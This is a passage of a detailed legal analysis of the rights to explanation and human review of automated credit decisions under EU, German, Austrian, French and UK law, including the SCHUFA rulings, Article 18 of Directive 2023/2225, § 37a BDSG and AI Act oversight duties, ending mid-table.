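The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more, including how it weighted the most influential criteria. The Dresden court considered it irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the man. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. Because the Dresden court had not examined whether this had happened, the Federal Court set aside the parts of the judgments that went against SCHUFA and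 sent all four cases back.

**Proof of reliance.** In principle, the claimant still has to prove that the score was decisive. But the judges accepted that he can hardly know how a bank reached its decision, and that his right would be worthless if they demanded too much proof. He only needs to show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that, at around that time, the company or an affiliate made an adverse decision on a contract with him. The court then presumes that the decision was largely due to the score, unless the bureau casts doubt on this.

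For example, it is enough for a woman to show that a bank refused her a loan the day after SCHUFA sent it her score. SCHUFA might respond with the bank's record that her income would not have covered the instalments.

The judges expressly rejected the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including those in Nuremberg and Munich. SCHUFA had also argued that the law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently. The judges replied that such a duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice, which rebuts one of the best arguments in the Nuremberg order.

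SCHUFA says that it calculates the base score only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to clients. The Dresden court has to determine whether that is true. If it is, no lender can have used the score, and the man has no right under the GDPR to have it explained.

For scores that did decide a contract, the explanation in the 2023 letter was not enough. Rating a type of data between "++" and "--" does not explain how SCHUFA arrived at the rating. SCHUFA has to set out its criteria understandably, show how it weights the types of data against one another, and address obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores for the same bank. The judges did not accept a general claim of trade secrecy, but they did not require SCHUFA to explain how scientifically reliable its scores are. They also found two of the claimants' requests too vague, and the claimants can now reword them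 in Dresden.

The new presumption will probably matter beyond requests for an explanation. Whether a lender drew strongly on a score also determines whether the bureau needed an exception at all, and it would be odd if courts made strong reliance harder to prove on that question. But the four judgments did not decide this, and they did not require SCHUFA or a lender to have anyone review a refusal.

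They do give SCHUFA a new reason to ask its clients how they reached their decisions. To rebut the presumption, it needs evidence about the individual applicant, and its standard contract is unlikely to be enough. Lenders may respond by recording the reasons for each refusal. An employee who makes the decision has to spend time writing them down, while software can log a reason, such as the applicant's income being too low, with almost no extra work. A bureau that wants reliable records may therefore prefer clients that automate their decisions.

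Both sides could claim success. SCHUFA announced that its appeals had succeeded, which was formally correct. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, explains that the court presumes the score caused the refusal if the refusal follows soon after it. Hubrig welcomes this presumption but objects that people can now get a full explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage. Someone who wants to check her score before applying for a flat or a loan has no right to a full explanation.

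Her objection matters in practice, because a mistake is much easier to correct before a refusal than after one. But it is hard to see how the judges could have avoided this result, since the GDPR guarantees this information for decisions with significant effects, and a score has no such effect until a lender uses it. The judges answered Janal's criticism on proof more fully, by relying on the principle she had accused the lower courts of neglecting.

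SCHUFA argues more broadly that credit checks protect consumers from taking on too much debt and keep defaults, and therefore interest rates, low. Its position paper reports that people who had settled a payment default within the past three years were ten times as likely to default as people without one. If its data predict defaults that well, lenders have good commercial reasons to rely on them heavily, which makes it harder for SCHUFA to argue in court that they don't. The paper asks legislators for a legal basis for scoring. With a valid one, SCHUFA would no longer need its clients to say that the score plays only a small part in their decisions.

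Even a complete explanation from SCHUFA does not get a refused applicant her loan. If she learns that she lost most of her points because of a stranger's debt, SCHUFA can delete the entry and calculate a new score, but only the lender can reconsider its refusal.

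## The right to human assessment in the revised Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires EU countries to let people who apply for consumer credit request human intervention from the lender whenever its assessment of them involved automated processing. This requirement has applied since 20 November 2026. Lenders must provide human review only on request, so the right sets no minimum number of cases that humans must examine.

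### The explanation, the review and the notice

Article 18(8) gives the consumer the right to "request and obtain" human intervention. This means she can have the assessment explained to her, state her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The explanation has to be clear and to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Recital 56 adds the main variables. The directive goes further here than Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not list an explanation among its safeguards. A lender that bought a score from a credit bureau can tell the applicant how much the score counted, but the applicant has to ask the bureau how it calculated the score.

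The assessment is a forecast of whether the consumer will repay, and the lender then decides whether to lend. Under Article 18(6), a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a loan after a negative assessment out of sympathy alone, and must first find something wrong or missing in the assessment. Under recital 54, the lender may still refuse credit after a positive assessment, and recital 56 adds that a review need not lead to credit.

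The paragraph entitles the consumer to "request and obtain" an explanation but only to "request" a review. A lender would have a weak argument for refusing a review on this basis, because the opening words entitle the consumer to obtain human intervention, which includes the review.

Article 18(9) may matter most in practice. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where applicable, inform her that the assessment is based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. She receives this information with the refusal, unlike the notice required by the GDPR.

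A consumer can request a review even if the lender has not refused her credit. If she asks for €10,000 and is offered €4,000, the lender has to inform her of this right under paragraph 8, even if it records the offer as an approval. It is less clear whether she can have a high interest rate reviewed, since the paragraph mentions only the assessment and the decision on granting credit. Recital 46 requires lenders to tell people when software has personalised the price, but it does not mention a review.

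A borrower who already has her loan risks little by asking for a human assessment. Under Article 18(7), the lender may not cancel the contract or change it to her disadvantage because the lender assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### One refused purchase

The revised directive covers credit below €200 and credit without interest and charges, both of which the previous directive excluded. It therefore applies when a shopper buys shoes for €180 and pays in three instalments through a buy-now-pay-later company. It does not apply when the shop gives her up to 50 days to pay, free of charge and without a third party. For large online shops, the limit is 14 days. Two customers who both pay a month later can therefore have different rights, depending on who gives them the credit.

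The company's software looks for other debts. In Germany it has to count earlier pay-later purchases because many small purchases can add up to more than a customer can repay, as iff's *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) explains. The software finds four open purchases worth €600 and refuses her within seconds. The company must then send her the notice under Article 18(9). If it refused her because of an entry in a credit database, it must also tell her what it found there, which database it used and which categories of data it considered.

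She asks for an explanation and learns that the four purchases counted most. One was a €350 coat, which she has already sent back. She writes to the company and attaches the return receipt. An employee checks it, removes the €350 and assesses her again with debts of €250. The company may grant the credit only if the new result is positive.

By then the shoes may have sold out, or she may have paid by card. The correction can still help with her next purchase if the company also updates its records. Fifteen minutes of an employee's time may cost the company more than it would have earned on the €180.

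### "Involves" instead of "solely"

Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a credit officer reads the whole file and makes the decision herself, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when software alone makes the decision.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 18(8) and (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing |
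| Does it prohibit automated decisions? | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
| Who has to comply | The firm that makes the decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender |
| When a person must take part | In every decision if no exception applies, otherwise usually on request | On request |
| Notice of the right with the refusal | Not expressly required | Required |

Keeping a review band therefore does not exempt a lender from Article 18. In MeridianLink's example, software refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and a credit officer decides on 250. If she refuses 100 of them, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the right to human intervention to the 300 at most, but under Article 18(8) of the directive all 400 can ask for a review. The lender may have to reassess a file that one of its employees has already read. Unlike the GDPR, the directive gives a lender no reason to keep the band.

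Taken literally, the trigger covers almost every loan application in Europe, because few lenders assess applicants without querying a credit bureau or using a program that subtracts spending from income. The French news site La Pause Info says in *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (La Pause Info, 2026) that the processing need not involve artificial intelligence and can consist of rules or thresholds. The legislators knew the word "solely" from the GDPR and chose a different one, which weakens any objection from lenders that the trigger cannot have been meant to include a calculator on an employee's desk.

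The notice in paragraph 9 is worded slightly more narrowly, for assessments "based on" automated processing. A lender whose staff treat the score as one factor among several could argue that its refusals need not include the notice. The lender would gain little from this argument, since paragraph 8 separately requires it to inform the applicant of her right.

A lender cannot use Article 18 as an exception to the GDPR's prohibition either. Article 18(8) contains some of the safeguards that such an exception needs, but nothing in it permits software to decide alone, and the legislators wrote in recitals 30 and 56 that the directive leaves the GDPR unaffected. Paragraph 9 suggests that the legislators expected lenders to use automated assessments when refusing credit. But a person can make the decision after an automated assessment, so the paragraph does not show that software may refuse people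 without an exception.

### What a review has to include

Article 18 regulates the review itself only in outline, leaving several gaps that a lender could use to do as little as possible.

The lender must announce a refusal without delay, but Article 18 sets no time limit for the explanation or the review. If software alone refused the applicant, she can also rely on the GDPR, which normally gives firms one month to act on such a request. That deadline does not cover refusals by a credit officer, and a month is too long to help a shopper at an online checkout.

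**The reviewer.** The directive provides for review "by the creditor" and does not require a reviewer who is new to the case. A credit officer could therefore review her own refusal, though she is unlikely to assess it afresh. Recital 77 calls for competent staff, including back-office employees, but lets lenders prove this competence for the company as a whole. The tests of authority, competence and information that data protection authorities apply under Article 22 of the GDPR are a sensible guide, because the directive uses the same term, "human intervention". No court has yet had time to confirm that these tests apply.

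**New evidence.** The paragraph lets the applicant state her view but does not mention documents. She has a strong argument for having them considered if they correct a mistake, since Article 18(3) requires the lender to base its assessment on accurate information and to verify it appropriately. A lender that ignored the receipt for the returned coat would be relying on a figure it had reason to think was wrong. Her argument is weaker if her situation has changed since the refusal, for example because she has found a better-paid job. The lender could then ask her to apply again.

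Nothing prevents the reviewer from looking at the score that led to the refusal, and a ban would make little sense if the score is accurate. The difficult case is an employee who corrects an entry, reruns the software and sends out whatever it produces. La Pause Info describes the aim as having a person take up the file instead of automatically returning the same result, which fits the words "human assessment" in paragraph 9. Rerunning the software may be a reasonable part of the review, but the employee also has to be able to disagree with the new result.

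Recital 28 states that lenders should provide information, including explanations, free of charge. It does not mention reviews, although a fee would be hard to reconcile with the right to obtain a review. The lender also has no express duty to explain why it upheld a refusal, so the applicant may receive a detailed account of the first assessment but only a single sentence about the review.

### Changes since the 2021 proposal

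The Commission presented its draft on 30 June 2021, and the final text appeared on 30 October 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021). The draft already covered assessments that involved profiling or other automated processing. It excluded mortgages and loans above €100,000, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)347* (2021) shows, and the final directive kept both exclusions.

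In the draft, human intervention to review the decision was separate from the right to an explanation and the right to "contest" the assessment and the decision. In the final text, human intervention consists of all three rights, and the consumer can "request a review" instead of contesting the result. This weaker-sounding wording probably makes little practical difference, because paragraph 9 still refers to a procedure for contesting the decision. Including the explanation in human intervention suggests that a person should be involved in it. A lender takes a risk if it sends explanations written by software that nobody has read, though having an employee check and send them is probably enough.

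Another change reduces what a reviewer can do. The draft would have let a lender grant credit despite a negative assessment in specific and well-justified circumstances, such as loans for students or for exceptional healthcare costs. An employee could have used this exception for someone who did not fit the model. The final directive has no such exception. Under recital 55, the lender instead considers these circumstances as part of the assessment, for example where there is evidence that a student loan will bring future income. The employee can still help the student, but has to justify doing so on the grounds that the student is likely to repay.

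In Germany, lenders and consumer groups also argued about other parts of the reform. iff calls a one-week waiting period for payment protection insurance a decisive issue in the political process. In its lobbying registration, *Nationale Umsetzung der Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie (EU) 2023/2225* (2025), Deutsche Kreditbank wanted practical digital solutions and no unnecessary hurdles for customers who take out a product. Review on request fits these aims well because it does not slow down the sale. The consumer federation vzbv (2025) asked for the law to state clearly that lenders must document the information they collect in each assessment. A reviewer can find a mistake much more easily if the lender has kept the data that the software used.

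### Germany, France and Austria

Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2225*, 2023). They had little freedom over the content. According to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the directive generally allows neither stricter nor looser consumer protection. A parliament could therefore hardly use its consumer credit law to require that a person check every refusal. Under recital 13, states remain free where the directive has no harmonised rule, and iff sees some room in the directive's undefined terms. A national deadline for reviews might be allowed on these grounds, but a lender could argue that the EU legislators deliberately set none.

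**Germany** adopted its law about six months late. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) set 20 November 2026 as the main starting date, so the delay shortened the time lenders had to prepare but did not postpone the right. The committee also added a separate provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act.

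The right is in § 30 of that act, as amended by the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). A borrower can demand "das Eingreifen einer Person", the intervention of a person, which "includes" the directive's three elements. The lender must inform her of these rights once the automated processing is complete, a matter of timing that the directive leaves to the member states. This duty extends to approved applicants. The section also covers payment deferrals, including the shopper's three instalments.

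Mortgage applicants have less protection, because § 30 gives them no right to have a person check the result of an assessment that relies on automated processing. A lender that refuses a mortgage after such an assessment must disclose the processing. The lack of this right may affect few people, since lenders usually review mortgage applications individually.

Under § 43, a lender commits an administrative offence if it fails to inform borrowers correctly, completely and on time. The section lists no offence for a careless review or for ignoring a request. Like the German fines over credit card refusals, these offences give lenders a reason to inform borrowers better. Associations can still seek an injunction against a lender that ignores requests, because the act also adds § 30 to the consumer protection rules they can enforce this way.

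The revised directive also prohibits banks from basing the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness, including reviewers, on the number or share of consumer loan applications they approve. This removes one reason to approve unaffordable loans, but banks can still reward staff for the number of files they close in a day.

**France** also applied the right from 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info. In the site's summary, which closely follows the directive, a lender that refuses an application must disclose the automated processing, and the applicant can have the assessment explained, respond to it and ask for a new examination. The site advises readers to keep the refusal, or a screenshot of it, and to write to the lender through the channel it names.

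**Austria** was late too. Parlament Österreich's summary of the draft mentions new rights to information and a right to human intervention. The lower house, the Nationalrat (2026), debated the bill on 21 May 2026, and the upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), followed on 3 June. A speaker there defended the stricter credit checks as protection against debts that people cannot repay. This aim can conflict with the interests of an applicant who asks for a review, since she wants a loan that the lender considers too risky.

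If a country still had no such law on 20 November 2026, applicants there could not rely on the directive against a private lender, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private firms. In 1996, the Court of Justice held that a Spanish borrower in a dispute with the company El Corte Inglés could not rely on an earlier consumer credit directive that Spain had failed to implement in time. National courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can. Where they cannot, a refused applicant has only the GDPR, which does not help her if an employee made the decision.

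### Whether the rest of Article 18 requires a person

The other paragraphs of Article 18 make credit checks more demanding, but a lender can meet all their requirements with software. The assessment has to be "thorough", and recital 53 makes lenders responsible for checking creditworthiness "individually", which means assessing each applicant. Software can do that for thousands of people a day.

The same is true of the data. The lender must obtain information on income and spending and verify it, where necessary with independent documents. A program can read a payslip or, with the customer's permission, her bank account. Some lenders may have an employee look at documents the program cannot read, which would create a small amount of ongoing human review, though less as the programs improved.

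Article 18(4) requires lenders to establish and document their procedures and to keep the information they used. In *Verbraucherkreditrechtsänderungsgesetz 2026* (2026), Austria's justice ministry (Bundesministerium für Justiz) expects businesses to face €6.87 million in administrative costs, of which €5.55 million is for documentation. The ministry's cost table doesn't include human review, but it covers only information duties, so this doesn't prove that the ministry expected no reviews. The German government estimated yearly costs for business of just under €26 million, of which about €25 million came from information duties, leaving little for additional credit officers.

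Article 18(11) prohibits lenders from basing an assessment exclusively on the consumer's credit history, but it does not require a person to read the application. A pay-later company that has so far looked only at a bureau's score can comply by adding income data to its model, just as a lender might to reduce its reliance on a SCHUFA score.

The paragraph may cause more difficulty for lenders that refuse everyone with a negative bureau entry, as many firms in iff's earlier survey did. If the software stops at the unpaid bill without checking income, the refusal rests on credit history alone. A lender can answer that Article 18(1) requires an assessment before a contract, and that it makes no contract with the people it refuses. The purpose of preventing excessive debt supports this argument, but paragraphs 8 and 9 clearly deal with refused applicants, so the legislators also had refusals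 in mind. Even if the lender loses this argument, it can comply by letting the software finish the calculation before refusing the applicant.

iff also points out that the German law does not define exactly which information a lender must collect, because the effort has to be proportionate to the type, length, amount and risks of the loan. For a €180 purchase, a proportionate check is likely to be a quick automated one.

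### Reaching a person when buying financial services online

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, also uses the term "human intervention", but with a different meaning. It covers financial services bought at a distance, for example on a website or in an app. If the firm explains its product through online tools such as a chatbot, the customer can ask to deal with a person before signing, and in justified cases afterwards.

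That person helps her understand the contract and judge whether it suits her. The employee does not have to open her credit file, explain a score or reconsider a refusal, and a call centre worker with no access to lending decisions can do the job. This right is less useful for consumer loans than for insurance or investments, because the credit directive has its own rules on explaining the product and they take precedence.

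Lenders may want to use one help desk for both purposes. A button that connects a refused applicant with an employee satisfies Article 18(8) only if that employee, or a colleague who takes over the request, can reopen the assessment and change the decision.

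## Laws that loosen or tighten the requirement

Legislators can change how many cases people review even if lenders keep the same cutoffs. A new exception to Article 22 of the GDPR lets software refuse applicants whom an employee would otherwise have had to consider, and limits human review to those who ask for it. A rule that reserves certain decisions for people increases human review, however good the software is. In 2026 Germany and the United Kingdom made automated decisions easier to justify, and the EU has been debating a similar change to the GDPR. EU laws on artificial intelligence and platform work call for more human oversight, mostly of systems and sometimes of individual cases.

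### Germany's exception for scoring

The SCHUFA ruling cast doubt on whether Germany had a valid law authorising credit scores. Legislators responded with § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which replaced the older scoring provision, § 31, on 20 November 2026. Under the text the Bundestag passed on 17 April 2026, Article 22's prohibition does not apply when a firm creates or uses a probability of someone's future behaviour to decide on a contract with her, or when a credit bureau forecasts her ability and willingness to pay, taking debts into account. The exception therefore covers both scores that lenders calculate themselves and scores they buy.

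For the lender in MeridianLink's example, this could remove the legal reason for routine human review. If its software refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants because of their scores, the lender no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract. An employee has to look only at the refusals that applicants contest.

The score has to meet several conditions:

- It may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, nor the person's age, sex, name, address or social media activity.
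- It may not use payments into or out of bank accounts.
- It may not concern a minor.
- A recognised statistical method must show that the data are relevant to the forecast.
- The firm may not use the score for any other purpose.

A bureau may also count an unpaid debt only in certain situations, such as when a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it. Otherwise, the creditor must usually have sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that a bureau might record the debt. If the debtor disputes the debt, the reminders and warning are not enough. This helps people whom a creditor has mistaken for someone else, provided the reminders reach them.

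On request, a firm that creates scores must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weight of the most influential ones, the scores themselves and who received them. It must also explain how informative the score is. The Bundestag committee report suggests stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates good payers from bad ones, and comparing the person's score with scores in other parts of the population. § 37a therefore requires more than the Federal Court of Justice did in October, when it did not require anything from SCHUFA about scientific reliability.

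### A decision by a natural person

Section 37a(5) gives people the right to contest a decision based on such a score, to state their own view and to have a natural person make a decision. A 2024 government draft contained the same rights in its paragraph 6. *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern* (2024), by Germany's consumer federation vzbv, called them essential to keep consumers from being powerless against a score.

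The committee wrote that the paragraph adopts the GDPR's minimum standard, so a court may not read much more into "decision by a natural person" than into the GDPR's "human intervention". The wording does sound stronger, because an employee who reruns the software and forwards the result has intervened in some sense but has hardly decided anything. The committee also calculated the cost of this right as the cost of answering people who contest a result, so it evidently did not expect firms to have someone check every refusal.

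Each firm must honor these rights for its own decisions. A woman who is refused a loan largely because of her SCHUFA credit score can therefore ask SCHUFA for a human decision on the score and ask the lender for a human decision on the refusal. The second request will usually be more useful, because only the lender's employee can consider her income.

vzbv had also asked for a duty to tell people when a score led a firm to refuse, change or cancel a contract. It argued that people check their data and use their rights only once they know that the score counted against them. The final § 37a contains no such duty. Borrowers receive a notice under § 30 instead, but someone whose application for a mobile phone contract fails does not. She has the same right to a decision by a person and less chance of hearing about it.

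### Refusals that the German exception does not cover

The exception in § 37a applies to probabilities, and many automated refusals do not depend on one. Many firms in iff's survey refused anyone with a negative bureau entry. A program that does this calculates no probability, so the wording of § 37a does not cover it. Nor does it cover a program that subtracts spending from income and refuses everyone with too little left over. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so a lender might not succeed by describing such rules as crude forecasts. Unless another exception applies, an employee still has to take part in these refusals.

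The ban on account data also creates a difficulty for lenders that want to rely less on SCHUFA's score. If a lender adds data from an applicant's bank account to its own model and its software refuses her based on the new score, the lender cannot use § 37a for that refusal. It could take her income from a payslip instead, since the ban concerns account payments. The committee adds that special legal duties to consider income remain unaffected, which leaves some doubt about whether a lender can use § 37a when it relies on account data to fulfil such a duty.

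Section 37a also leaves the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent in place. The AfD, an opposition party, predicted in committee that applicants would consent to the use of the banned data in return for better terms. This is a fair objection to the bans, though the validity of such consent is often doubtful in lending.

It is also uncertain whether § 37a meets the Court of Justice's requirement that a national exception contain safeguards against errors and discrimination. Its bans on using certain data and its statistical test address both. But the section contains no express duty to correct errors, and a court would have to decide whether the GDPR's general rules on accuracy are enough without one.

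### The authorities' resolution and industry's objections

Germany's data protection authorities interpreted § 37a in a resolution of 26 November, six days after the law took effect. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) treats § 37a purely as an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, not as a legal ground for using personal data, which a firm must find in Article 6.

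This reading narrows the law. Paragraph 2 lets firms create or use such scores "only" under its conditions, which could be read as a ban on all other scoring. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, EU law would not allow Germany to set such a general rule. If a credit officer has real influence on the decision, § 37a does not apply directly. The firm should still consider the reasons behind the lists of data and debts when it weighs its interests against the applicant's. If it relies on a contract or a legal duty, it has to consider the lists when it checks whether it needs the data.

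A lender that wants to use addresses or account payments therefore has a modest reason to keep people in the process. If a credit officer makes the decision, the lists are one consideration among several, whereas software relying on § 37a may not use the data at all. The resolution weakens this incentive because the lender has to justify using the data in either case.

Businesses objected mainly to the limits on data. Bitkom (2026), an association of more than 2,200 digital companies, argued in February that criminals use certain addresses, such as large apartment blocks, unusually often for fraudulent orders, so banning addresses from scores would make fraud easier and forecasts worse. It wanted to keep the old rule, which prohibited only scores based exclusively on address data. HDE's *Verbesserung der Regelungen zum Scoring im Entwurf für einen § 37a BDSG* (2024), a lobbying entry by the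 German retail federation, also opposed the ban and asked legislators to restrict the section to credit bureaus.

The committee partly answered the point about fraud by explaining that automatic address matching in online retail falls outside § 37a, and that firms may still use the underlying data to prevent fraud under the general rules. It did not accept that addresses belong in a credit score, and wrote that the old rule had been easy to circumvent by adding other data. vzbv had given a better reason in 2024, arguing that a person who always pays on time should not get a worse score because her neighbours don't.

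Bitkom also complained that the section covers far more than the external scoring in the SCHUFA case. The wording is that broad, but the committee expected it to affect only about a dozen firms. That figure fits credit bureaus but is hard to reconcile with a provision that covers anyone who "uses" a score, because many German banks have their own scoring systems.

None of these objections was directed at the right to a decision by a person. Bitkom cited the GDPR's right to human intervention as a reason applicants did not need the data bans. Review on request costs a firm little money if few people ask, whereas losing a useful variable affects every score.

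### Britain's general permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A British firm no longer needs a contract, consent or special law before it lets software make most significant decisions alone. It still needs a general legal ground for using the data, and it must provide safeguards.

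Article 22A keeps the test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. These decisions may be fully automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A lender could fall under this restriction unintentionally, for example if its software reads bank statements and counts payments to a clinic against the applicant.

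Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the firm must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, enable her to obtain human intervention and let her contest the result. As in the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent, a human reviewer has to look at the case only if she asks.

A British lender and a French one might handle 300 refusals in the same way, with no employee reading a file until an applicant complains, but the French lender takes a greater legal risk. It has to show that automation was necessary for the contract, and if it can't, it should have involved a person in every refusal. The British lender doesn't have to show this for ordinary financial data, so it loses the main legal reason to keep reviewing every refusal as a precaution.

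The new articles still give lenders one incentive to involve people, because the duty to offer the safeguards in Article 22C does not arise if a credit officer takes a meaningful part in a refusal. But reading every file properly costs more than answering a few requests, so few lenders will hire reviewers for this reason. Some may instead describe a quick check as meaningful, so the ICO's guidance on the term is important even though the general prohibition has gone.

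Under Article 22D, ministers can use regulations, with Parliament's approval, to change how much human review is required. They can specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and types of decision that do or do not count as significant. They can also add to the safeguards and set out how and when firms must provide them. Ministers could, for instance, give lenders seven days to complete a review, or specify that a check without access to the applicant's documents is not meaningful. They could also make a fairly light check sufficient.

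The best argument for the British approach is that it ends disputes over whether automation was necessary, which do little for applicants. A woman with a stranger's debt on her credit file gains more from a prompt review than from a legal argument over whether the bank could have hired more staff. But the old prohibition also protected people who never complained. Under the new rules, someone who doesn't understand the notice, or assumes the computer must be right, gets no human review. A British lender with customers in the EU must still follow the GDPR when deciding on their applications.

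### The Digital Omnibus and the word "necessary"

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposal would keep the three exceptions but allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks the proposal's progress.

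The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal with the member states' changes. Its recital 38 explains that a firm may use software even if a human could make the decision, but should choose the least intrusive option when several automated solutions are equally effective.

That last sentence could affect lenders more than the first. Data protection authorities currently ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and having an employee check refusals is an obvious example of such a method. Under recital 38, the lender would compare one program with another, and could argue that it no longer has to consider processes that involve people. Nearly every automated loan decision might then qualify as necessary, since a lender must decide before it signs a contract.

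Supporters of the clarification can point out that the strictest reading of "necessary" makes the contract exception useless to lenders, and business groups have welcomed the clarification for this reason. It would also give lenders across the EU the same rule. At present, a German lender can use § 37a, while a lender in a country without such a law has to rely on the contract exception.

Legislators could rule out the strictest reading without excluding human alternatives altogether. For example, they could let software approve loans but require firms to explain why an employee cannot check the refusals. The Commission's wording would have made that explanation unnecessary. In Germany, it would also have made § 37a's data bans easier to avoid, because lenders could have relied on the wider contract exception instead of the scoring exception.

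*The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. That criticism is right about the necessity requirement, but the proposed text was clearer than the current one in another respect. It stated that software may make such decisions "only where" an exception applies. This would have written the Court of Justice's prohibition into the article and ended any remaining argument that the prohibition applies only when people invoke it.

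The member states initially rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council appeared to have dropped it from its February compromise text, along with several other amendments to central parts of the GDPR.

Part of it returned two months later. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note by the Council presidency dated 17 April, describes a new version of Article 22 that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The clarification on necessity moved to recital 38, which says that a firm should not have to show that only software could make the decision. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* says the recital also confirms people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

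Even in a recital, the clarification could influence how courts read a word as vague as "necessary". It would probably defeat an authority's objection based only on the fact that a person could do the job, but it would help less against an objection that the lender could have an employee check refusals at reasonable cost. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform blog post, complained in June that most of what was left of the reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. In its view, the Council was delivering less reform than the Commission had proposed while strengthening the authorities whose strict readings had caused the problem.

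According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on 21 October. The European Parliament has its own amendments to consider. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 of them on the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy. Parliament and the Council have to agree on a common text before anything changes, and recital 38 may be revised by then. Until they agree, a lender that relies on necessity takes the same risk as before.

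### The AI Act: people who oversee the system

The EU's AI Act requires ongoing human oversight of AI credit scoring, but it generally doesn't require a person to be involved in each decision. It classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Two of its articles cover the people who oversee high-risk systems.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The company that develops the system must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its results, disregard or reverse any particular result, and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a computer too much.

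Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a lender, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Banks can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so some may need to change very little.

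The overseer must be able to reverse any result but doesn't have to examine every one. Suppose a credit officer sees that the refusal rate has risen from 30 to 45 percent since a software update. She stops the system, and the lender finds that the new version drops the last digit of some incomes. This is the kind of intervention Article 14 is meant to make possible, and she did it without opening any applicant's file. On an ordinary day, the software could send out all 300 refusals while she looked only at totals.

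For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces in camera footage, Article 14(5) generally prohibits the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Credit scoring is on the same list of high-risk uses but has no such rule for reviewing each case, so it is hard to argue that Article 14 implicitly requires a person to review every loan decision.

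Overseeing the whole system is better suited to finding discrimination, while reviewing individual files is better suited to finding errors such as a stranger's debt in an applicant's file. A lender that complies with the AI Act therefore still has to comply with the right to human review. Appointing an overseer does not exempt the lender from Article 22 of the GDPR either, because the overseer takes no part in most decisions.

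These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on that list. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its vote in June, presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions intact. The delay gives lenders 16 more months without a duty of oversight under the Act. Lenders with old scoring models may have longer still, because the duties generally apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in design.

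### Platform work: a person for every suspension

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, goes further than any of these laws for a small group of serious decisions. It covers drivers, couriers and others who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. The platform cannot avoid this requirement by showing that automation was necessary for the contract or that the worker consented. For other decisions, the directive requires both oversight of the system and review on request.

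| Subject | What the platform must do | When a person looks at the individual case |
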